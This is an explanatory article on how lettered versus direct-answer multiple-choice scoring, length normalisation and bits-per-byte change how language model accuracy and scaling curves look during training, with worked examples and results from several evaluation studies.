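# Bits-per-byte, multiple-choice accuracy and the effect of evaluation format on scaling curves

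## How one multiple-choice question becomes a score

Researchers use multiple-choice benchmarks, which are collections of exam-style questions, to measure what a language model has learned. Each question has a few options, one correct (the gold answer) and the rest incorrect (distractors). These questions are the most common test for models that have only learned to predict text, partly because no human has to judge the answers. Such a model assigns probabilities to pieces of text rather than selecting an option, so whoever runs the test must decide which pieces to look at and how to turn their probabilities into a score.

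That decision can change how a model appears to progress. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested the model OLMo-7B-0424 during its training on the same questions from the MMLU benchmark. When they listed the options in the prompt under the letters A to D and scored the letters, accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then began to climb. When they left the options out and scored the text of each answer, accuracy was above chance early in training and eventually levelled off below the lettered score.

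Finished models show the same disagreement. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of prompt on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of a set of grade-school science questions. Falcon-7B got 40.2% right when scored on answer texts and 25.9% when scored on letters. Mistral-7B got 50.1% on answer texts and 72.4% on letters. Mistral-7B's lead is therefore about 10 points with answer texts and more than 46 with letters.

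### What the model supplies

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) assume only this interface for the many models they compare. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

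An answer may be several tokens long, so its probability has to be built up piece by piece. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "iron" into "ir" and "on". If the model gives "ir" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt, and "on" a probability of 0.5 after the prompt plus "ir", the whole word has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. For long answers these products become tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood of the answer:

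```
log P(answer | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt)
                       + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1)
                       + log P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) + ...
```

The vertical bar means "given". A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and a log-likelihood closer to 0 means a more probable answer.

The models being evaluated are mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. Given only a question, a base model may well continue with another question, because many documents do. Evaluators therefore put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the test question. A test with five examples is called "5-shot". The examples do not change the model, but they make it more likely to continue with an answer in the right form.

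Most of the argument about scoring concerns the benchmark MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected its questions from practice exams and similar sources in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Each subject comes with five fixed examples for the prompt. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues report 14,079 test questions, while later evaluators, including Gu and colleagues, use 14,042.

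The results on those questions can be averaged in two ways. Gu and colleagues average within each subject first and then over the 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues say that every question should have equal weight and that the choice moves results by several percentage points. In the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested, the largest difference was 1.6 points, so the averaging method matters little compared with the choice between letters and answer texts.

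Researchers usually compare several such scores. They save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test each copy, or they train models of several sizes and test them all. Plotting the scores against training tokens, model size or total computation gives a scaling curve. The first published results on MMLU form a short one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%.

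Studies of this kind have since become very large. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu et al., 2026) used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions. Some of the movement in any such curve is noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge still varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters.

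### The lettered format

Gu and colleagues illustrate the scoring methods with a question about the material of Earth's core. It comes from ARC-Easy, the easier companion of ARC-Challenge, but has the same four-option form as an MMLU question. With the wording slightly shortened, the lettered prompt looks like this:

```
Question: Which material mainly makes up Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
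 D. quartz
Answer:
```

In a 5-shot test, five questions in the same layout stand above it, each followed by its correct letter. The model then computes its probabilities for the next token, and the evaluator reads off four of them:

```
prediction = whichever of A, B, C, D has the highest P(letter | prompt)
mark       = 1 if the prediction is B, otherwise 0
```

The word "iron" appears in the prompt, but its probability doesn't affect the score. To answer correctly, the model must match the right material to its letter and give that letter more probability than the other three. The score depends only on which letter is most probable, whether the four letters together have 90% of the total probability or 2%.

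Small layout details can interfere with scoring. Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token.

Some leaderboards do not use the probabilities. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang let the model write its answer and look for the letter in the text, because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities. This adds another source of error. Claude 3, for example, tended to reply in full sentences until they added an instruction to give a single letter. Anyone who runs a base model on their own computers can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities.

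### The direct-answer format

The other prompt contains no options:

```
Question: Which material mainly makes up Earth's core?
Answer:
```

The evaluator attaches each option in turn (" basalt", " iron", " magma", " quartz") and computes the log-likelihood of the attached text. The option with the best score is the prediction, which is again marked 1 or 0. The model generates no text, and the four options never appear together in its input. An option such as "none of the above" therefore makes no sense, but for ordinary answers the task is close to what a base model does in training, which is to predict how a text continues. According to Gu and colleagues, this format came into use with the evaluation of GPT-3, whose developers got much better results with it. Papers often call it the "cloze" format, after the fill-in-the-gap exercises used in schools.

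Answer texts differ in length, and this creates a difficulty that single letters do not have. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long correct answer can lose to a short wrong one merely because it is long. Evaluators use four versions of the score, one raw and three adjusted. Here *a* is the answer text and *q* is the prompt with the question:

| Normalisation | Score of an answer | What it does |
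|---|---|---|
| None | log P(a given q) | Tends to favour short answers |
| Per token | log P(a given q) ÷ number of tokens in a | Gives the average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer cuts the answer |
| Per character | log P(a given q) ÷ number of characters in a | Gives the average per character, however the tokenizer cuts the answer |
| Relative to the probability without the question | log P(a given q) − log P(a given only "Answer:") | Measures how much the question raises the answer's probability |

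The last of these corrects for rare wording as well as length. "Whirlpool bath" is a less probable phrase than "bathtub" even without a question, so the method subtracts each answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. This requires a second computation for every answer.

A variant of the per-character score divides by bytes, the units in which computers store text. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note by the research group behind a widely used testing program, describes this version. It explains that the program leaves out the per-token score because two models could give identical probabilities to every text and still get different per-token scores if their tokenizers split the text differently. The choice between bytes and characters hardly matters for English because, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025) points out, an English character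 usually takes up one byte.

Gu and colleagues disagree with the objection to per-token scores because the scores only rank the options of one question within one model, where the tokenizer is always the same. They also show that dividing by characters has its own oddities. In a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, it favours "yes" over "no" because "yes" has one more letter, and a negative number divided by three is closer to zero than the same number divided by two. The normalisation that gives the highest accuracy varies by benchmark.

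### Bits-per-byte on the gold answer

Bits-per-byte (BPB) starts from the same direct-answer prompt but uses only the gold answer:

```
BPB = −log₂ P(gold answer | prompt) ÷ number of bytes in the gold answer
```

The byte count uses UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, in which "iron" takes four bytes. The minus sign makes the result positive, so lower is better. Most software computes natural logarithms, so the formula in *TokEval* (2026) divides the summed negative log-likelihood by ln 2 (about 0.693) to get bits, and then by the number of bytes.

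Bits per byte (BPB) comes from data compression. The better a model predicts what comes next in a text, the less space is needed to store it. *Parameter Golf* (2026) explains that BPB is the number of bits needed to store each byte of text with a compression scheme that uses the model's predictions. A model that gave all 256 possible byte values the same probability would need 8 bits per byte, which is no compression.

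Developers often compute BPB over large bodies of ordinary text, but for benchmark questions they compute it over the answer alone. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question in which a woman tries to wash a dog and the model has to judge how the story continues. They calculate BPB only on the tokens of the correct ending, not on the start of the story, which is in the prompt, or on the wrong endings. Heineman and colleagues use the same definition, as does *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. The Olmo 3 developers use BPB to compare small models on tasks where accuracy provides too little information.

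Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes long and short gold answers comparable. It also reduces the tokenizer's influence, although *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the common belief that it eliminates it.

### One question at three checkpoints

The scores can diverge. Suppose a model receives the direct-answer prompt about Earth's core at three checkpoints during training. The probabilities of the distractors stay at 0.02 for basalt, 0.08 for magma and 0.01 for quartz, while the probability of iron rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and then to 0.16.

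At the first checkpoint, −log₂ 0.10 is 3.32 bits. Spread over the four bytes of "iron", that makes 0.83 bits per byte. Magma is less probable and costs 3.64 bits, but it has five bytes, so it comes to 0.73. (Basalt, at 0.94, and quartz, at 1.11, stay out of the running.)

| Checkpoint | Probability of iron | BPB of iron | Bits per byte of magma | Mark without normalisation | Mark per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
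| 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

Iron's BPB improves at every step, but the per-byte mark stays at 0 for the first two checkpoints and then jumps to 1. The mark depends on the margin, which is the score of the gold answer minus the score of the best distractor. In bits per byte, the margin goes from −0.10 to −0.04 to +0.07, and the mark changes when the margin passes zero, at an iron probability of about 0.133. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily through training without raising the model's accuracy until that answer overtakes the others.

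In the column without normalisation, iron has the highest raw probability at all three checkpoints, so the model is scored correct each time. Dividing by length is meant to keep long answers from being unfairly penalised, but here it puts magma, which is one letter longer, ahead at the first two checkpoints.

The other normalisations can give different results from the same probabilities. If the tokenizer split "basalt" into two tokens and kept the other words whole, basalt would cost 2.82 bits per token, against 3.32, 3.06 and 2.64 for iron at the three checkpoints. The marks would again be 0, 0 and 1, but the wrong answer ranked first would be basalt. The score relative to the probability without the question requires one more set of made-up numbers. Suppose the bare prompt "Answer:" gives iron a probability of 0.005, magma 0.001, and basalt and quartz 0.0005 each. Adding the question then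 makes magma 80 times as probable and iron only 20, 24 and 32 times as probable, so the model is wrong at all three checkpoints. The same answer probabilities can therefore give three correct answers, one or none, depending on the normalisation. Iron's BPB is the same under every normalisation because it involves no ranking.

How bytes are counted can also matter. In practice, the text after "Answer:" begins with a space, which Gu and colleagues count as part of the answer's length. With that extra byte, iron is at 0.612 and magma at 0.607 at the second checkpoint. The mark is still 0, but the two answers are only 0.005 apart.

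None of these numbers determines the result in the lettered format. The probability of "B" after a list of four options is a separate quantity. A model could raise the probability of "iron" from 0.10 to 0.16 in the direct-answer format and still give all four letters about the same probability.

### What changes between lettered accuracy and bits-per-byte

A comparison of a lettered accuracy curve with a BPB curve for the same model changes three things at once:

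1. The string scored. Lettered accuracy rests on the probability of a single letter, and BPB on the probability of the answer's own words. The prompt usually changes along with the string, since letters need a list to refer to. The two can be separated, however: Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid format that lists the options without letters and scores their text.

2. Whether distractors count. A mark for accuracy depends on every option, while BPB depends on the gold answer alone. Had magma risen to 0.15 by the third checkpoint of the example, iron's BPB would still have been 0.66, but magma would have stood at 0.55 and the per-byte mark would have been 0.

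3. Whether the result is cut to right or wrong. Accuracy turns each question into a 1 or a 0 and discards the size of the margin. BPB keeps the full number, so a small change in the gold answer's probability always leaves a trace.

Other scores lie between these two. Direct-answer accuracy uses the answer text, as BPB does, but still ranks the options and cuts the result to right or wrong. Qian and colleagues also compute a conditional probability, which is the gold answer's share of the total probability of all the options. In the example, without normalisation, it goes from 0.48 to 0.52 to 0.59, so it takes the distractors into account without cutting anything off. Arranged in this order, each score differs from the one above it in a single column:

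| Score | String scored | Do distractors count? | Cut to right or wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered accuracy | Letter | Yes | Yes |
| Direct-answer accuracy | Answer text | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional probability of the gold answer | Answer text | Yes | No |
| BPB of the gold answer | Answer text | No | No |

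## Why lettered questions stay near chance and then jump

To answer a lettered question correctly, a model has to read all the options in the prompt, identify the one that answers the question, match it to its letter, and make that letter the most probable next token. A model that knows the answer can still get the question wrong by failing at one of these steps, and its accuracy doesn't show which one.

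Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the connecting step "symbol binding". In their example, a question has the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. When they reversed the order, so that A stood for French beans, GPT-3 still gave A the highest probability.

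They turned this into a measure that does not depend on knowledge. They asked the model each question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and counted how often it chose its most frequent answer. A model that picks "iron" in every order scores 100%, even if iron is wrong. A model that always answers A picks each option in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 25%. On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on program code, was about twice as consistent as GPT-3.

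The two models also differ in which format suits them. The table shows accuracy in percent on three benchmarks, taking the best of three normalisations for the answer texts:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, answer texts | GPT-3, letters | Codex, answer texts | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

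Codex scores 8 to 10 points higher than GPT-3 with answer texts and 27 to 42 points higher with letters. If the answer-text scores fairly reflect what the two models know, most of Codex's gain with letters came from handling the format better. Across 20 datasets, Codex did better with letters than with answer texts on all but four, by 9.7 points on average.

### Why the score is about 25%, and why it wanders

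Consider a model that knows every answer but cannot bind letters. Its choice of letter has nothing to do with which text stands beside which letter, so its knowledge never reaches the score. Its expected accuracy depends only on how often it picks each letter and how often the gold answer happens to sit there. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, give the average share of gold answers at each letter across MMLU's subjects, which yields:

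```
accuracy = 0.231 × (share of A picks) + 0.245 × (share of B picks)
         + 0.254 × (share of C picks) + 0.270 × (share of D picks)
```

A model that spreads its picks evenly across the four options scores 25%, one that always picks A scores 23.1%, and one that always picks D scores 27.0%. GPT-2 comes very close to always picking A. Moore and colleagues found that it answered almost every question correctly when the gold answer was A and almost none otherwise, for a total of 23.1%. When they rearranged the options so that the gold answer was never A, its score fell to 0.7%. When they instead excluded just one of B, C or D as the gold answer, it scored about 33%, because A was now correct a third of the time.

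A lettered score near chance can therefore change without any learning. If a model answered A to every question at one checkpoint and D to every question at the next, its MMLU score would rise by almost four points. Random guessing on 14,042 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the rise would look like progress. Scores on single subjects can change more, because their correct answers are less evenly spread across the four letters.

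Letter preference can also affect scores along a curve of model sizes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found no consistent letter preference within a family, even when every size was trained on the same data. The MMLU scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models all fall within the range that letter preference alone can produce, so their order is not evidence of which model had more knowledge.

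### When the letter step appears in training

In the OLMo-7B-0424 run, lettered accuracy left chance after about 400 billion tokens and then overtook direct-answer accuracy. Gu and colleagues interpret this jump as the model learning the format, and their results for small finished models support them. These are the accuracies of four base models in percent:

| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, answer texts | MMLU, letters | MMLU, answer texts |
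|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 25.4 | 68.3 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 24.3 | 69.5 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |

Pythia-6.7B gets 72.6% of the ARC-Easy questions right when scored on answer texts but 24.9% of the same questions right when scored on answer letters, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the lower score. From Pythia-1B to Pythia-6.7B, the MMLU score on answer texts rises by 6.6 points while the score on letters falls by 1.1, so a scaling curve based on letters would show no gain from the larger model.

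In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a task that requires no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt says, for example, that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours under letters. Every model they tested could produce the colour word when the prompt had no options, so any failure with letters had to come from the format. They put each correct answer in all four positions, so a model that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25%.

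They ran this test on checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, a later release in the same series as OLMo-7B-0424. Accuracy rose from nearly random to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps (parameter updates), a short part of the run. Some checkpoints that had mastered the colour test still did poorly on harder benchmarks, so the model did not need to be good at harder questions before it could learn to answer with letters.

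The model's probabilities changed more slowly than its accuracy. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the correct letter usually had the highest probability, but only by a small margin. The model put nearly all its probability on that letter only much later. Accuracy doesn't measure that margin, so the curve looks more abrupt than the change inside the model.

#### What happens inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues also used activation patching to look for where fully trained models produce the letter. They ran a model on a question with the correct answer at A, ran it again with the correct answer at B, and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the copied part carries the choice, the model's answer switches. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 0724 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the output of layer 24 switched the answer. Most of that effect came from a single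 attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter.

When the options carried the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model's middle layers first favoured A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and the model switched to the right labels only around layer 29. This extra step may explain why some models do worse with unfamiliar labels.

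*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gives more direct evidence that choosing an answer and choosing its letter are separate operations. Wong and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the winning option from the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option in the prompt, the probes could already predict the winning option's position in the list. They could predict its letter only close to the point where the model had to answer. To separate position from letter, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without moving the texts. The early probes still found the winning text but no longer predicted its letter. When answering a question, both models therefore seem to select an option first and its letter afterwards. Because both models were already fully trained, the result cannot show whether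 models learn the two operations in that order.

#### Does the model know the answer in both formats?

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) give reasons to doubt an assumption behind the explanation so far, that the model has a single store of knowledge it can reach once it has learned to use letters. They tested 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, at 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, asking for each fact in six formats, including plain completion, open questions and multiple choice. They counted a format as working once the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in it. Completion reached that point at 70,000 steps and multiple choice at 99,000, the same order as in the OLMo-7B-0424 run.

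They then tested whether a fact the model could already retrieve in one format was also available in another working format. It was not available by the expected checkpoint in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases (50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model). These cases cover all six formats, so they do not isolate the step from completion to letters. They suggest, however, that a model that learns to use letters would still fail to answer by letter some questions it can answer by completion.

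Transfer also depended on how the model had first retrieved a fact. Facts it had first retrieved by producing the answer carried over to most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it had first picked out from given options or statements, the range was 3% to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. A lettered score could therefore understate what a model knows before the jump and, after it, include some correct answers that the model could not have produced unaided.

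### Letter preferences after the jump

A model that scores above chance can still be biased towards certain letters. Zheng and colleagues moved every gold answer in MMLU to the same letter and retested the models without examples in the prompt. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% with the gold answers at A, and 41.2% with them at D. GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% to 74.2%. Llama-30B's scores at the four letters average 53.4%, close to its original result, because MMLU spreads its gold answers fairly evenly. The overall score therefore looks stable even though many individual marks depend on the gold answer's position.

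A model that tends to choose A may be biased toward the letter or toward the first option in the list. Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU varied with the position of the correct answer, as a standard deviation over the four letters. The standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal layout and 5.1 when the labels were shuffled, so that the first option might be called C. It fell to 1.0 when the labels were removed and the model was asked for the text of an option. The letters were therefore the main cause of the variation in this model. Other models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a clear bias toward certain positions without the labels.

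Removing the letters also lowered accuracy in most of the models, so Zheng and colleagues advise against it. They prefer to estimate the model's bias toward each letter and correct for it. Their method treats the probability of a letter as the product of the model's general bias toward that letter and the probability it assigns to the text beside it. They estimate the bias by reordering the options on a small sample of questions, then divide the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate.

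A more expensive method rotates the options of every question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses it for models that chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options said and however many examples the prompt contained. The evaluator asks each question four times, so that every option stands once beside every letter, and adds up the log-probabilities:

```
score of an option = sum, over the four rotations, of
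                     log P(letter beside that option | prompt)
```

If each option appears once under every letter and its probabilities are summed, a constant bias toward A adds the same amount to all four options and does not affect which one is chosen. However, rotating the options this way does not enable a model to match letters to option texts. If the letter probabilities do not depend on the texts, all four options get the same sum and the model stays at chance. Gu and colleagues considered rotating the options but decided that the small gain in reliability did not justify the extra computation.

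The examples in the prompt can also introduce a letter preference. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) used 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary gold answer. Nobody can know the answers, so accuracy should be 25%. The study tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, moving the gold answer to a chosen position in both the test questions and the five examples. No model averaged below 40%, and some had median scores above 95%. GPT-OSS, one of the models that wrote out its reasoning, explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples.

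When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the chosen option, the median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several came close to 25%. The test is deliberately extreme, since ordinary benchmarks do not put all the correct answers in the same position, but it shows that chance level is a reliable baseline only if the example answers are balanced. Gu and colleagues chose their own five examples for most benchmarks to avoid imbalanced sets, such as four As and one B.

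Training can also shift the preference. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports tests of Qwen and Llama models on questions with ten options, A to J, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. Models that had just been trained on two-option questions picked A and B too often, while those trained on ten-option questions used the letters much more evenly. Letter bias can also survive fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* and attributed it to weak symbol binding. They reduced the bias by training the models on the contents of the options as well as the letters.

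### Reporting the better of two formats

Neither format works well for every model, so the OLMES standard requires evaluators to run each benchmark both with letters and with answer texts and to report the higher score. Gu and colleagues argue that a weak model's lettered score is a poor measure of what it knows, while a strong model's answer-text score understates what it can do. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of their 15 models scored near chance with letters and above chance with answer texts. Llama3-70B, a strong model, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts.

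Robinson and colleagues explain that the direct-answer format falls behind partly because the model scores each option separately and cannot compare it with the others. Rare wording can also lower the probability of the correct answer. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, Shakespeare's line may be less probable as English than an invented alternative. Such effects limit the direct-answer score no matter how much the model has learned.

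Gu and colleagues found that on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, even the strongest models scored higher with the direct-answer format than with letters. In both benchmarks, the task is to find the natural continuation of a text, much as in training.

If a report gives only the better of the two scores, one column or curve may combine results from two different tests. In the OLMES results for MMLU, StableLM2-1.6B has 40.4% and OLMo-7B has 40.5%, but StableLM2's figure comes from letters and OLMo's from answer texts. Along a training run, the reported curve switches from the direct-answer score to the lettered score when the lettered score overtakes it. The curve can bend upwards at that point even if the model's knowledge is growing at a constant rate. Where the two scores are close, picking the higher one also turns some random fluctuation into apparent improvement. Publishing both curves avoids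 these problems and requires no extra evaluation, since the evaluator has to run both tests anyway.

The choice affects how large an improvement appears. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), which announced the model that Gu and colleagues call OLMo-7B-0424, reported a score of 52 on MMLU, 24 points above the previous version. The previous version must therefore have scored about 28, not far above chance. Under the better-of-two rule, the gain is about 14 points, from 40.5% to 54.4%. The score of 28 evidently understated the older model's knowledge. The 14-point gain is not a clean measure of new knowledge either, because it compares the older model's direct-answer score with the newer model's lettered score.

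### How training data move the jump

If the jump marks the point where a model learns the format, practice with the format should make the jump come earlier. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding instructions with answers to the training text. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

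They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To compare them fairly, they fitted a curve with a flat part and a rising part:

```
accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N
```

*C* is training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and *c* is the point on the logarithmic scale where accuracy starts to rise above chance. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average advantage of newer models at equal training compute. On lettered MMLU, that advantage was 7.3 points.

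Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks. They total about 30 million tokens, far fewer than in a normal training run. After fine-tuning, the newer models' advantage was 0.5 points and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained the most, and many went straight from chance to well above it.

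Fine-tuning changed the ranking of model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model was at chance, so making Pythia larger seemed useless. After it, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Qwen 1.5's developers had included instruction data in its training, whereas Pythia's training text probably contained little such data.

Fine-tuning also moved the onset of above-chance scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and fitted the curve again each time. The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line against the logarithm of computation explains:

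| Practice questions seen | Computation at which MMLU leaves chance (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 practice questions, accuracy began to rise above chance at less than a twentieth of the original compute. This lowered the model size needed from about that of Pythia-6.9B to about that of Pythia-410M.

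A second experiment, which needed no extra training, is evidence against the objection that the practice questions might have taught the older models facts as well as the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score on answer texts, and rewrote them as lettered questions. On answer texts, newer and older models differed by about one point or less. With letters, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU on answer texts instead of letters reduced the newer models' lead to less than one point. If the newer models had known more, or had memorised the test questions, they should have kept some of their lead on answer texts.

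The division by date is only a proxy for what each model saw in training, which many developers do not publish. For a more controlled comparison, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models, fine-tuning one copy of each sufficiently large model and leaving another unchanged. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU, a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. When both groups then received the same fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

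The same study helps separate the effect of format from that of the metric. Some researchers attribute sudden jumps, in multiple choice and elsewhere, to metrics that count answers only as right or wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also scored lettered MMLU with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all the options and has no such cut-off, and the sharp rise remained. Direct-answer accuracy rose much more smoothly, even though it has the cut-off. For these models, the format accounts for more of the jump than the cut-off does.

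The jump at 400 billion tokens is specific to OLMo-7B-0424 and its training data, and is not a general threshold for MMLU. Ai2 trained this model for its first 2 trillion tokens on Dolma 1.7, a collection that includes Flan, a large set of tasks written as instructions with answers. The second training stage used a richer mixture, but it came long after the jump and cannot have caused it. A single run cannot show how much earlier the jump came because of Flan. A model trained on less material of this kind might well rise above chance later, and one trained on more might do so earlier. Size, architecture and the rest of the data can also affect the timing, so the later jump of a 13-billion-parameter model, near 800 billion tokens, does not by itself show that it acquired knowledge more slowly.

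Robinson and colleagues suggest that models can learn symbol binding from text that doesn't look like an exam, such as program code, which constantly uses short names and list positions to refer to longer contents. Codex's results fit this idea. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, was hardly more consistent than GPT-2 itself, so training on code alone does not seem to be enough for a small model.

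A model can also lose the ability to answer by letter after acquiring it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that some of its models became worse at answering with a single letter after continued training on ChemPile, a collection of chemistry texts. Asking in a full sentence which option was best, and scoring the letter that completed the reply, recovered their answers. On a standard lettered benchmark, those models would have appeared to lose knowledge they still had.

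## How counting only the top choice makes curves irregular

Accuracy curves can be uneven even for direct-answer questions, which don't use letters. As the Earth's core example showed, the mark for a question changes only when its margin, the gold answer's lead over the best distractor, passes zero. This is also true in the lettered format, where the model has the added difficulty of binding letters to answers.

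### From margins to accuracy

If *m* is the margin of a question and *N* the number of questions, then:

```
accuracy = (number of questions with m > 0) ÷ N
```

Suppose that training raises every margin by the same small amount *d*. Questions with a positive margin were right already, and questions with a margin far below zero are still wrong. The only new points come from questions where the gold answer was behind by less than *d*:

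```
gain in accuracy = (number of questions with −d < m ≤ 0) ÷ N
```

The slope of an accuracy curve therefore depends on how fast the margins rise and on how many of them are just below zero at that point. If many margins are close together, even steady learning produces an uneven curve.

A made-up benchmark has ten questions. Their margins start at +0.50, +0.20, −0.05, −0.41, −0.43, −0.45, −0.47, −0.49, −0.90 and −1.50, and each rises by 0.10 from one checkpoint to the next.

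| Checkpoint | Average margin | Questions right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.30 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | −0.20 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | −0.10 | 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 3 | 30% |
| 6 | +0.10 | 8 | 80% |
| 7 | +0.20 | 8 | 80% |

The average margin climbs in equal steps. Accuracy stays at 30% for four checkpoints and then jumps by 50 points, when the margins of the five questions that started between −0.41 and −0.49 all cross zero at once. It then stays flat until checkpoint 11, when the next question's margin turns positive. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model stopped learning for a while and then suddenly improved.

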